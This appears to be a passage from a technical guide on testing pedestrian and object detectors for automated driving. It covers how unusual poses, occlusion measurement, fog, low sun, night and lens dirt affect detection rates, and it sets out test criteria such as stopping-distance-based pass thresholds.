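The experiment is more informative about the shape of the acceptable set than about its size. Correct answers clustered around certain rotations and close distances, while confident errors appeared throughout the space. When the team varied pitch and roll, 83% of the sampled poses fooled the network on all 15 four-wheeled vehicles. The successful poses formed separate regions, so a tester who assumed a single smooth boundary could enclose several of these regions along with the failures between them.

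### People and newer networks

Larger training sets have helped a good deal. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, found that very large networks trained on hundreds of millions of images or more were quite robust to unusual poses. The best, a version of EfficientNet, failed on only 14.5% of random poses. This figure can't be compared directly with Alcorn's 97%, because the newer test rotated objects but did not cover the same range of distances.

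Ollikka and colleagues then compared networks with people. They rendered 51 objects both upright and rotated, and asked each viewer to choose between two labels, so guessing would score 50%.

| Viewer | Accuracy on rotated objects |
|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
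| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |

The five networks had scored 99.6% on upright objects. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, since the researchers chose nearly half of the rotated images because EfficientNet had failed on them. On the other rotated images, the networks averaged 80%, still far below the score of people with time to look. The networks tended to make the same mistakes, while people made different ones even when they had only 40 milliseconds, which fits Ryan and McDermid's warning about human intuition. Because the networks shared so many mistakes, switching to another supplier's network may not remove the weakness.

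The last three models in the table are vision-language models from 2024, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Later tests of such models mostly measure spatial reasoning. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), twelve models judged whether an object had rotated and were right 87.8% of the time on average, with the strongest close to perfect, but they were much worse at estimating the angle. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that models could recognise a rotated image but could not predict from the original what it would look like after rotation. A braking system needs only to find the overturned bus, which neither test measures.

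Some benchmarks test viewpoint more directly. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) introduced ImageNet-V+, a set of nearly 100,000 images from viewpoints that an automated search found to fool a classifier. The set is useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often they fail in ordinary use. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested general-purpose vision models on viewing angles missing from their reference images. DINOv3 and CLIP performed fairly well, while SigLIP2 and TIPS got substantially worse at extreme angles. All the models had difficulty with thin objects, such as a guitar stand.

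*Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) distinguishes accidental viewpoints from uncommon ones. An accidental viewpoint hides the object's structure, as when a painting is edge-on to the camera. An uncommon viewpoint shows the structure, but from an angle that is rare in training data. More training images may fix failures at uncommon viewpoints, while failures at accidental ones may need another camera position.

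### Current detectors

The largest of these tests on pedestrians, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), ran eight detectors on real street images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. It used annotated joint positions to classify each person's legs and elbows, and annotated body angles to separate front, side and back views. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of the pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people whose legs were straight and close together than for everyone else. Side views, which often show people crossing the road, had a miss rate 3.0 points higher than front views and 6.3 points higher than back views.

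The averages hide large differences between detectors. The larger of two YOLOv12 models missed no more people seen from the side than from the front at this threshold, but its miss rate differed by 12.1 points between leg positions. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6% of all pedestrians, and MGAN missed 41.9%. Testers therefore can't assume that poses that are difficult for one detector will be difficult for another.

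These are also associations from uncontrolled street scenes. People who stand with their legs together may be waiting in crowds or behind parked cars more often than people who are walking, so leg position may not be what causes the misses. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis for people taller than 110 pixels, so small image size is unlikely to explain it.

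The camera's position also affects accuracy. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) used YOLO26, a detector trained on general photographs, to find vehicles in images from raised roadside cameras. Its bounding boxes were less accurate on these images, and the developers had to train it further on simulated and real roadside images. *Generating Roadside LiDAR Datasets from Vehicle-Side Datasets via Novel View Synthesis* (2026) reports a similar problem for lidar. A detector scored 66.1% on a standard accuracy measure at familiar junctions but 38.1% from new viewpoints, although other features of the new sites may have contributed. A carmaker that moves a camera from a saloon's windscreen to a lorry's roof should repeat its pose tests.

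Training labels can also create a pose limit. Bougacha and colleagues trained two runway detectors with the same design and settings. The first learned to find runways only when the aircraft was within the permitted range of poses, while the second also learned to find them when the aircraft was slightly outside that range. Of 8,178 test runways in this outer band, the first detector found 4,632 and the second 7,808. The first detector's training had treated such runways as background, so its misses don't show that the runways were hard to see.

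### People who are not standing or walking

Pedestrians lying on the road are rare but at high risk. In Japan, 33.0% of collisions with them are fatal, more than double the rate for upright pedestrians, according to Barua and Hitosugi (2026) in *A Multi-Modal AI System for Detecting Pedestrians Lying on the Road*. They add that regulatory tests and the main pedestrian datasets leave out people who are not upright. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues report in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* that, from 2026, Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, is widening its assessments to focus on the robustness of systems such as emergency braking.

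People lying on the road are harder to detect simply because they take up less height in the image. With the camera from the earlier example, a standing adult at 40 metres is 38 pixels tall, but a body lying across the road and 30 centimetres thick is only about 7. Barua and Hitosugi estimate that standard driver assistance systems detect 21.4% of people lying on the road at night. Their performance data come from simulation, so this figure is a good reason to run physical tests but a weak estimate of how real cars perform.

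Researchers usually stage such tests with mannequins. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), a dataset for farm vehicles, includes mannequins falling into or lying in the path between rows of fruit trees, as well as people on ladders. These unusual poses make up about a sixth of the images from the apple orchard but only a seventeenth of those from the orange grove, where taller grass also hid more of the bodies. Shen and colleagues included kneeling and lying figures in their drone images, and note that lying people are rare in COCO, the photo collection used to train their detectors. Further training on real and synthetic images helped most with these rare poses.

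A broad pose category can hide a detector's failures on crouching people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues group anyone whose knee is bent by more than 12 degrees with walking people. If a detector missed most crouching children, the group's result might hardly change. The factor table avoids this by making crouching a separate level.

Wheelchairs and walking aids change a person's outline. *PMMA* (2026) compared seven detectors on people using mobility aids and found cane users the hardest, partly because the detectors confused them with pedestrians who had no aid. For emergency braking, that confusion matters much less than a complete miss, so testers should count the two separately. *WheelPose* (2024) shows examples of wheelchair users whom a model with standard training missed completely but detected after further training on synthetic images. The original model rarely had trouble with wheelchair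 users seen from the front, so a tester who photographed them only from that angle could have concluded that it needed no further training.

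## Varying occlusion

The factor table gives five levels for the occluded fraction and four for the occluded region, but these don't fully define a test condition. If a test plan specifies only a pedestrian who is "40% occluded", one tester could photograph someone behind a low wall 10 metres away and another someone in a crowd at 40 metres. The testers might also disagree about whether either person is 40% occluded, because datasets define and measure occlusion differently.

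### Why equal fractions differ in difficulty

The number of visible pixels depends on distance as well as the occluded fraction. With the camera from the pose examples, a standing adult is 151 pixels tall at 10 metres and 38 at 40 metres. Suppose the person's bounding box is 0.41 times as wide as it is tall, the person fills half of it, and a van hides 80% of the person. About 930 pixels of the person remain visible at 10 metres, but about 60 at 40 metres.

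Which part of the body is hidden also matters. By a medical rule of thumb explained below, the legs make up 36% of the body's surface, the same as the head, upper torso and upper arms together. In their street images, Khoshkdahan and colleagues also compared miss rates for people with a given joint hidden and people with the same joint visible. The miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when a lower-body joint was hidden, compared with 12.2 points for the arms and shoulders and 4.7 for the head. This suggests that a car bonnet hiding the legs makes a person harder to detect than an obstacle hiding the same area of the upper body. The figure for the head is a poor guide, though, because nearly half the pedestrians had a hidden eye, and many of them must have been facing away from the camera.

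The obstacle's shape may matter too. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) tested a model that estimates which way an object is facing. The model was right to within 30 degrees in 44.0% of cases when a black rectangle covered 70% of the object's bounding box, and in 63.0% of cases on a separate set of images with 60 to 80% occlusion. Some of this difference may come from how occlusion was measured in each set.

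When one person partly hides another, a detector can find both and then discard one. Many detectors finish with non-maximum suppression, which deletes a box if it overlaps too much with a higher-scoring box of the same class, on the assumption that both show the same object. If two boxes of equal size share a fraction s of their area, their IoU is s/(2 − s), so s = 0.7 gives an IoU of 0.54. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit of 0.5 for this step. At that limit, the step could delete a pedestrian who is 70% hidden behind another pedestrian, but normally not one who is 70% hidden behind a car, because the car belongs to another class. The recent detectors YOLO26 and YOLO27 rely less on this step, but *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) warns that removing it does not solve severe occlusion.

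Nearby objects can make a detector miss an item even when they don't hide it. In *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026), Yuanzhi He placed a grocery item in a simulated scene and surrounded it with a ring of other items that left it in view. As the ring grew, the share of scenes in which the detector Grounding DINO reported the item fell from 100% to about 40%. A tester who attributed this drop to occlusion would be wrong, because clutter caused it.

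A body also hides parts of itself, as when someone seen from the side shows only one arm. Tests of heading and posture already cover this, so testers should treat it as part of pose to avoid varying it twice.

Truncation, where the edge of the image cuts off part of the object, should have its own entry in the test record because it affects the nearest pedestrians most. At 2 metres the adult in the example would be 754 pixels tall, so an image 576 pixels high would cut off at least 24% of their height even if no object blocked the view.

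In video, the timing of the occlusion is also part of the test condition. Someone walking at 5 km/h behind a van 5 metres long disappears for 3.6 seconds, or 108 frames at 30 frames per second. A system that tracks people from frame to frame could predict that this person will reappear, but it could not do so for someone who was behind the van from the start. Testers should therefore record how long the person was visible beforehand and how long they stayed hidden.

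### How datasets define and measure occlusion

Three common ways to measure the occluded fraction each give a different answer when a pedestrian stands facing the camera behind a parked car that hides both legs but not the hips or hands.

The oldest way to measure occlusion uses two boxes, one around the visible part of the body and one around the annotator's estimate of the whole body. For the CityPersons dataset, annotators mark the top of the head and the point between the feet, guessing where necessary, and software draws the full box from these points, making it 0.41 times as wide as it is tall. If a pedestrian is 100 pixels tall, the full box is 41 pixels wide and covers 4,100 pixels. A visible box 36 pixels wide and 50 tall covers 1,800 pixels, or 44% of the full box, so the occluded fraction is 56%.

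Pixel masks mark exactly which pixels belong to the person. If V of these pixels are visible with the obstacle in place and V₀ without it, the occluded fraction is 1 − V/V₀. For example, if 1,160 of 2,000 pixels remain visible, the person is 42% occluded. Measuring V₀ requires a second image without the obstacle. Testers can easily make one in a simulator, or they can paste an obstacle onto a photograph of a fully visible person. An ordinary street photograph has no matching image without the obstacle.

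*An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much of a pedestrian's body surface is visible. A program looks for 17 points on the body, such as knees and elbows, and checks which ones are visible. Each body part counts for a fixed share of the surface, adapted from a rule doctors use to assess burns: 9% for the head, 18% each for the upper and lower torso, 4.5% for each half of an arm and 9% for each half of a leg, so a pedestrian with only the legs hidden is 36% occluded.

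The table applies the class limits of five datasets to these three measurements.

| Dataset | Classes by occluded fraction | Body surface: 36% | Pixel masks: 42% | Boxes: 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Pedestrian | Partial 1–35%, heavy 35–80% | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
| CityPersons | Reasonable up to 35%, heavy 35–75% | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
| EuroCity Persons | Low 10–40%, moderate 40–80%, strong above 80% | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
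| Tsinghua-Daimler | Low below 10%, partial 10–40%, heavy 41–80% | Partial | Heavy | Heavy |
| Multispectral Pedestrian | Partial up to 50%, heavy above 50% | Partial | Partial | Heavy |

The same person can thus be classed as having low, partial, moderate or heavy occlusion, depending on the dataset. Dataset comparisons often list EuroCity's middle class as "partial", but it does not overlap with Caltech's partial class. A detector's score on "partially occluded pedestrians" therefore means little unless the dataset is named.

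Occlusion estimates based on boxes can be far too low or far too high. If a lamp post hides the middle of someone's body, a box around the visible parts is as large as the full box, so the occluded fraction comes out as zero. A fully visible person who is 100 pixels tall but only 25 wide, perhaps because they are standing sideways, fills 61% of the standard full box. This person is therefore counted as 39% occluded and put in the heavy class. Feifel and colleagues show a case in which the usual CityPersons test subset leaves out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. They use pixel masks to sort people by whether they are hidden by objects, other pedestrians or both.

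The body surface method's estimate rises in steps. It stays at 18% as an obstacle rises from the ankles to just below the knees, then jumps to 36% when the obstacle covers the knees. Even so, on 200 images with pasted obstacles, Gilroy and colleagues found that it agreed with pixel masks better than the box method did. Both the masks and the body points came from learned models, which sometimes failed on blurred or low-resolution images or when the person resembled the background. Such images are probably also hard for the detector under test, so testers who measure occlusion automatically may lose the cases they most need.

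### Detection rates as occlusion increases

In the same year, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) used their method to test seven detectors that were popular at the time in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*. They collected 724 images of 820 pedestrians who were between 0 and 99% occluded, some by real obstacles and some by pasted ones, and divided the pedestrians into ten bands by level of occlusion.

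Pedestrian detection rates generally began to fall markedly at about 50% occlusion, but RetinaNet's began to fall at about 30%. These limits are approximate because some occlusion bands held as few as 55 pedestrians, and with that few, a detection rate of 50% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

SSD and SSDlite detected most people at up to 60% occlusion, but they produced roughly 100 times as many false positives as Faster R-CNN. In one image with a single occluded pedestrian, SSD returned 84 boxes. Only one was correct, and its confidence was about 0.2, so a confidence threshold of 0.5 would have removed it. Faster R-CNN returned four boxes for the same image, and its correct one had a confidence of 0.88. A detector that seems to tolerate occlusion may therefore miss occluded people once the developer sets the threshold high enough to keep false positives at an acceptable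 level for the vehicle.

The researchers also separated the 568 people whose heads were visible from the 252 whose heads were hidden. The three detectors in this comparison got worse as occlusion increased in both groups, so a visible head was not enough to keep detection reliable. Head visibility could still make a difference at a given occlusion fraction. The bands averaged only about 25 people with hidden heads, too few to reveal a modest effect.

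Later results still show a large gap between occluded and visible pedestrians. On KITTI's road scenes, the detector in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of visible ones. The occluded pedestrians were also farther away, at 16.9 metres on average compared with 13.2, which would make them look about 22% shorter. This difference in size seems unlikely to explain a miss rate nine times as high, but only a test at fixed distances could separate the effects of distance and occlusion.

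Overall scores are a poor guide to this gap. Feifel and colleagues list published CityPersons results as miss rates averaged over several rates of false positives. The detectors F2DNet and APD had almost equal miss rates on the reasonable subset, at 8.7% and 8.8%, but 32.6% and 46.6% on the heavy subset. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* calls for benchmarks that report results by occluded fraction and object density as well as a single average.

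The scoring rule can also create an apparent limit. Suppose the true box encloses the whole body, but the detector draws its box around only the visible part. If an obstacle hides the lower 60% of the body, the IoU is at most 0.4, and a tester who requires 0.5 will record a miss even though the detector found the person. Detectors trained on the COCO photo collection tend to box only the visible part because COCO's boxes are drawn that way.

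The choice between visible-body and full-body boxes may explain part of a result from Khoshkdahan and colleagues. When they trained the small YOLOv12 model further on CityPersons, whose boxes cover the whole body, the extra misses associated with a hidden ankle or knee fell from about 33 percentage points to 21. But the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%, so the model must also have missed more people whose legs were in view. Scoring each result against both the visible box and the full box would show how much of a gap comes from the choice of box.

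### A child behind parked cars

Track tests specify the layout of obstacles in metres, which avoids arguments about occlusion percentages. In Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a child dummy moves out at 5 km/h from behind two parked vehicles, the smaller of which is nearer to its path. The approaching car travels at 10 to 60 km/h, by day and by night, and would hit the dummy at one of three points across the car's front. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) sets the car's path 1 metre from the larger parked vehicle and the dummy's path 1 metre beyond the front of the smaller one.

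These distances determine when a camera can first see the child dummy. The table assumes a car 1.8 metres wide, a camera on its centreline 2 metres behind the bumper, parked vehicles in line and tall enough to hide the dummy, and an impact at the middle of the car. It shows when the middle of the dummy comes into view and how long the car then has before it must brake at 9 m/s² to avoid a collision.

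| Car's speed | Distance when the child comes into view | Braking distance | Time left before braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 8.4 m | 1.7 m | 1.2 s |
| 40 km/h | 16.1 m | 6.9 m | 0.8 s |
| 60 km/h | 23.7 m | 15.4 m | 0.5 s |

If the dummy is 40 centimetres from front to back, it takes about 0.3 seconds to emerge, so the occluded fraction falls from 100% to zero within nine frames. A detector that needs 80% of the dummy to be visible responds about 0.17 seconds later than one that needs 20%, and at 60 km/h that delay is a third of the available time.

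Euro NCAP also lists three variations: the dummy starts closer, it walks between the two vehicles, or the larger vehicle stands nearer to the dummy's path. Manufacturers normally support their claims about these variations with real driving data, and Euro NCAP runs its own track test only if its secretariat asks for one. The public evidence is therefore stronger for the standard layout than for the variations.

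The German motoring club ADAC kept the child scenario the same and changed the dummy's clothes. According to Fakti.bg's news report *ADAC*, all six cars in the night test recognised a child in dark clothing, but only the Mercedes CLA recognised one with reflective clothing and a school backpack. ADAC had first found a speed at which each car could avoid an ordinarily dressed pedestrian, according to tv3.lt's *ADAC bandymas atskleidė pavojingą automobilių saugumo sistemų trūkumą*. The failures are therefore better evidence about the effect of clothing than about occlusion.

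Even prompt detection may come too late to prevent a collision. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran out from behind a double-parked SUV into the path of a driverless Waymo car. CBS News' *Waymo car hits child near Santa Monica elementary school* reports that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo said its system detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, according to The Independent's *Waymo hits child near California elementary school*. If so, a better detector could have done little with the same view at the same speed.

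### Missing information and model failure

When an obstacle hides a person completely, and no shadow or reflection of them is visible, the image is identical to one of the same scene without the person. A detector given only this image must return the same output in both cases. It can therefore detect the person only by chance, and a miss doesn't mean that it failed to use information in the image.

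A test can separate these cases from model failures by measuring visibility independently of the detector. In He's simulated scenes, the simulator counted the target's visible pixels, and the target was classed as visible if there were at least 40. When twelve other items stood between the camera and the target, it was visible in only 12% of scenes. Grounding DINO still reported the target in 91% of the scenes where it was hidden, because the detector had found a similar item nearby. None of its confident boxes overlapped the target enough to count as correct. A tester who checked only whether the detector reported the right kind of object would have recorded a success rate of over 90%.

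The problem also occurs in real video. In 138 frames, the visible area of the tracked object had shrunk to less than 30% of its usual size. Grounding DINO returned a detection of the right kind of object in 99% of these frames, but 94% of its boxes missed the tracked object. Some of these frames may not involve occlusion, because changes in distance can also shrink the visible area.

In the simulated scenes, remembering a target's last known position did not help much in telling whether it was hidden, because the obstacle appeared in almost the same place in the image. The test used the distance between that position and the detector's box. With the detector OWLv2, it scored 0.72 when the remembered position was exact and 0.53 when it was typically off by ten pixels, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was a simple position check, so full video trackers may do better.

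For a pedestrian detector, testers can render each scene once as planned, once without the obstacle and once without the person. The version without the obstacle shows whether the detector can find this person when nothing blocks the view, and the version without the person shows whether it reports someone there even when nobody is. If the detector misses a person who has some visible pixels, testers can show the planned image to people and to other detectors. If any of them reliably pick out the person, and don't report one in the version without the person, the image contained enough information and the model failed to use it. If none do, the cause remains uncertain, because a better detector might still succeed.

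Testers should count misses of completely hidden people and misses of visible people, but report them separately. Suppose that obstacles hide the person completely in 200 of 1,000 scenes, and the detector finds 640 of the other 800 people. It finds 80% of the people who are at least partly visible and 64% of all the people. Retraining could raise the 64% to 80% at most, because the remaining 20% are completely hidden. Detecting more people would require another view or a slower approach that gives the person time to emerge. In He's scenes, moving the camera made the target visible every time.

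## Varying light, weather and the state of the camera

Pose and occlusion limit how much of a pedestrian faces the camera. Light, weather and the condition of the lens can further reduce the detail that the image captures. Low sun and a dirty lens, both missing from the factor table, can degrade the image as much as fog or rain.

### Darkness, low sun, rain and snow

In the dark, fewer photons reach each pixel, so random variation in their number matters more. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. That is 1% of the signal for 10,000 photons but 10% for 100. The camera can amplify the signal, which amplifies the noise too, or keep the shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves relative to the camera. With the 1,024-pixel camera from the earlier examples, a car turning at 20 degrees per second smears the scene by about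 9 pixels during a 30-millisecond exposure, while a pedestrian 40 metres away is about 15 pixels wide.

Training on more night images may not improve poor detection at night. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) reports that the detector YOLOv5 gave vehicles much lower confidence scores at night than by day and often missed them, although nearly half of its training data showed night scenes.

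Low sun can reduce contrast by pushing pixels to their maximum value (255 in an ordinary image). Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 40 and the wall behind it 120. If sunlight scattering inside the lens adds 200 to both, the coat reaches 240 but the wall stops at 255, so the difference between them shrinks from 80 to 15. A shorter exposure prevents this but darkens the pedestrian.

The sun can also cause flare, a line of bright spots from reflections inside the lens. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) added artificial flare to road images and measured average precision, a score that combines results at all confidence thresholds and is high when a detector finds most objects with few false positives. Across four single-camera car detectors, the score fell from 87% to 60% for the least affected and from 89%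 to 57% for the most affected.

Rain adds streaks to the image, and wet roads reflect headlights and streetlights. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) added fog and rain, each at seven intensities, to road images and ran six object detectors on them. Accuracy fell steadily as the fog thickened but changed more erratically with the rain, so results at two rainfall rates don't reliably predict results at the rates in between. Snowflakes hide small parts of the scene, and bright snow on the ground can make a camera with automatic exposure shorten its exposure, which makes people look darker in the image.

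### How fog removes contrast

Fog scatters some of an object's light away from the camera and scatters daylight towards it. If an object has brightness J in clear air and stands d metres away, the camera records

I = J·e^(−bd) + A·(1 − e^(−bd))

where A is the brightness of the fog itself and b, the extinction coefficient, describes how quickly the fog removes light. The part with A is the same for a pedestrian and for a wall just behind them, so it cancels out of the difference between the two. That difference shrinks to a share e^(−bd) of its original size, which is also the share of light that gets through.

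Visibility is the distance at which a person can only just make out a black object against the horizon. According to WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization, the physicist Koschmieder proposed in 1924 that the eye needs a contrast of 2%. This gives

V = ln(1/0.02)/b ≈ 3.9/b

At a visibility of 100 metres, b is 0.039 per metre, so an object 50 metres away keeps e^(−0.039 × 50), or about 14%, of its contrast. The coat and the wall, which differ by 80 brightness levels in clear air, then differ by only 11. If image noise is about 5 levels, the difference falls from 16 times the noise to about twice the noise.

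MOR, the fog scale in the factor table, uses a contrast threshold of 5% instead of 2%, so it equals about 3.0/b. A visibility of "100 metres" can therefore describe two different fogs. At 50 metres, 22% of the contrast remains if the 100 metres is an MOR, compared with 14% under the 2% definition. Testers should record which definition they used, or b itself.

Both definitions are based on human eyesight, and a detector may need more or less contrast than a person. If an object has contrast C₀ in clear air and the detector needs a contrast of c, the detector's range is

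d = ln(C₀/c)/b

In fog with b = 0.039, a detector that needs 10% contrast can find an object with an original contrast of 90% at up to 56 metres, but an object with an original contrast of 30% at only up to 28 metres, so changing a person's coat could halve the range. Real detectors have no single contrast threshold, so the formula is more useful for choosing test levels than for predicting results.

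Koschmieder's law also assumes even lighting along the whole line of sight, as WMO points out. Headlights break this assumption. Their light crosses the fog twice, so only about 2% of it is left after travelling to a pedestrian 50 metres away and back. They also light up the fog just in front of the car. Daytime fog results therefore don't apply to night driving.

### Dirt, ice and droplets on the lens

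Ceccarelli and Secci listed how each part of a camera could fail, then simulated the failures in 130 configurations. To simulate a dirty lens, they laid 36 pictures of dirt over road images. The four single-camera detectors averaged 84 to 88% precision, almost as good as with a clean lens. With five pictures of raindrops, they averaged 67 to 74%, and the worst picture reduced one detector's precision to 21%. Two detectors that use a pair of cameras did better, but only one of their two lenses had droplets on it.

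The best raindrop picture had almost no effect, so "raindrops on the lens" is too vague to serve as a test level. Testers could photograph an evenly lit white board through the lens and record how much of the image the droplets distort and where. They should also vary droplets separately from rainfall, because a lens can be badly spotted in drizzle or freshly wiped in a downpour.

### Physical scales and arbitrary ones

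A boundary is useful only if someone on the road can tell which side of it the vehicle is on. The table lists scales that make it possible to tell and settings that usually don't.

| Condition | Scale measurable in the field | Common software setting |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Light falling on a surface, in lux | Brightness multiplier |
| Low sun | Height above the horizon and direction, in degrees | Random flare |
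| Fog | Visibility or MOR, in metres | Fog density in per cent |
| Rain | Rainfall, in millimetres per hour | Precipitation in per cent |
| Snow | Visibility in metres, or melted depth in millimetres per hour | Severity from 1 to 5 |
| Dirt, ice, droplets | Share of the image affected (no standard scale) | Choice of overlay picture |

Testers can calculate the sun's position from the time and place. For fog, weather stations have automatic sensors that measure meteorological optical range (MOR), according to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*. Testers can set the MOR in a fog chamber. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) compared cameras in a French chamber at four visibility ranges between 10 and 60 metres. The chamber is only 30 metres long, so testers can't place a pedestrian 60 metres from the camera. For *What happens to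 a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), researchers filled a chamber with dense fog and let it clear, so a single run covered visibilities from 10 metres to over 300 in about ten minutes.

Recorded driving data are less helpful because real datasets rarely state the visibility, according to *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*. Some researchers convert software settings into physical measurements. In *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), a study of a model that plans a car's path, a fog setting of 0.3 corresponds to about 500 metres of visibility and 0.7 to about 100. It represents dusk by multiplying brightness by 0.4, which is much harder to relate to lux. By BSI's definitions, day and night differ in illuminance by a factor of more than 2,000. Darkening a finished photograph also does not add the noise or blur of a real night image.

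Older robustness benchmarks such as ImageNet-C apply artificial corruptions at severities from 1 to 5. These severities are fine for comparing models on the same images, but they can't define an operating boundary because a car's sensors don't measure fog on this scale, and severity 3 in another benchmark may look quite different. The steps may also be unequal, so a failure between 2 and 3 could correspond to a small or large change in the weather.

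A fog setting can look like a physical quantity without corresponding to a real visibility. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten strengths of fog to videos of drones filmed from the ground, with coefficients from 0.05 to 0.14. Their method has no information about distance and places the thickest fog at the centre of the image, so the coefficient doesn't correspond to a real visibility, even though putting 0.05 into Koschmieder's formula would give 78 metres. At the lightest setting, a YOLOv5 detector's mean average precision (average precision averaged over object classes, and here also over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95) fell from 0.567 to 0.373. When they spread the fog evenly with the same coefficient, it fell only to 0.492. At the heaviest setting, it was 0.022 with the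 centred fog and 0.114 with the even fog.

The experiment still shows how a detector fails. More than 90% of the total drop in score had occurred by the sixth of the ten fog levels, which comparing only clear air with the thickest fog would not have revealed. The remaining boxes fitted the drones about as well as before, so fog mainly made the detector miss drones rather than misplace them. Training on an equal mix of clear and foggy images raised the score at the fifth level from 0.088 to 0.408 but lowered it in clear air from 0.567 to 0.515.

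### Stop signs and stopping distance

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have proposed a pass criterion that comes from the car's physical limits. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) require a perception system to recognise a stop sign while the car can still stop before reaching it. They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

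D = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. The car covers the distance s·r/3.6 before it starts to brake and the rest while braking. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h) with a one-second reaction, D is 25.8 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

The team tested five detectors trained on the COCO photo collection (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR) in CARLA, a driving simulator. The simulated car approached a stop sign at a steady 30 mph, and at each distance the team averaged the five confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. The average passed if it reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign and stayed at or above that level as the car got closer.

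One set of 972 scenes combined four degrees of occlusion with three levels each of cloud, rain and fog (0, 33 and 67% on CARLA's scales), three sun heights (10 degrees below the horizon, and 23 and 57 degrees above it) and three compass directions for the sun. Another 1,056 scenes used more extreme weather, more kinds of obstacle, and signs with altered colours and textures.

In clear weather with an unobstructed sign, the detectors passed easily. Fog and sun height had the largest effects of the five weather factors. The table shows eight difficult scenes that the team describes in detail.

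| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it finally reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance hiding part of the sign | about 0 | 13.6 m |
| Night, 67% rain, ambulance | about 0 | 12.6 m |
| Day, 67% rain, 33% cloud, ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Night, 33% rain, 33% fog, 67% cloud, ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Low sun, 57% fog, 100% rain and cloud, tree | 0.70 | 8 m |
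| Clear day, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Sun ahead but below the horizon, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Low sun, 71% fog, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The model fails in all eight scenes by a wide margin. The car travels 13.4 metres during the one-second reaction time, so even recognition at 13.6 metres leaves almost no room to brake. Confidence also fluctuated as the car approached. In the night scene with rain, it climbed to 0.68 at 16.6 metres and dropped to 0.55 three metres later, which could make a car start braking and then release the brakes.

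These scenes are weaker evidence about combined conditions than they seem. The ambulance caused most of the delay by itself, and adding rain, fog or darkness reduced the final distance by only another metre or two. With the altered sign, fog lowered confidence at 25.55 metres, but the detectors reached the threshold sooner than in clear air. The scene with the sun ahead was meant to show glare, but it placed the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, where a real sun couldn't shine into the lens.

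The team's use of the criterion also has two weaknesses. They judged rainy scenes by the dry stopping distance, so a system that recognised the sign at 40 metres in rain would pass even though the car needs 50.7 metres to stop. They also averaged over five detectors, and that average isn't the detection probability of any one of them. If four detect the sign with a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the average is 0.72 and the group fails, though a car using one of the four might have stopped.

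The researchers checked the simulation with a real car on two runs, with a human driving and a person standing partly in front of the sign. On the run at 10 mph, average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 5.8 metres. On the run at 25 mph, it stayed near zero until the car was inside the stopping distance of 19.8 metres, and reached 0.75 at about 13 metres. Delayed recognition and sudden drops in confidence both occur with real images, but two runs are too few to show how often they occur, and neither run tested fog, rain or low sun. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur.

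### From a detection curve to a boundary

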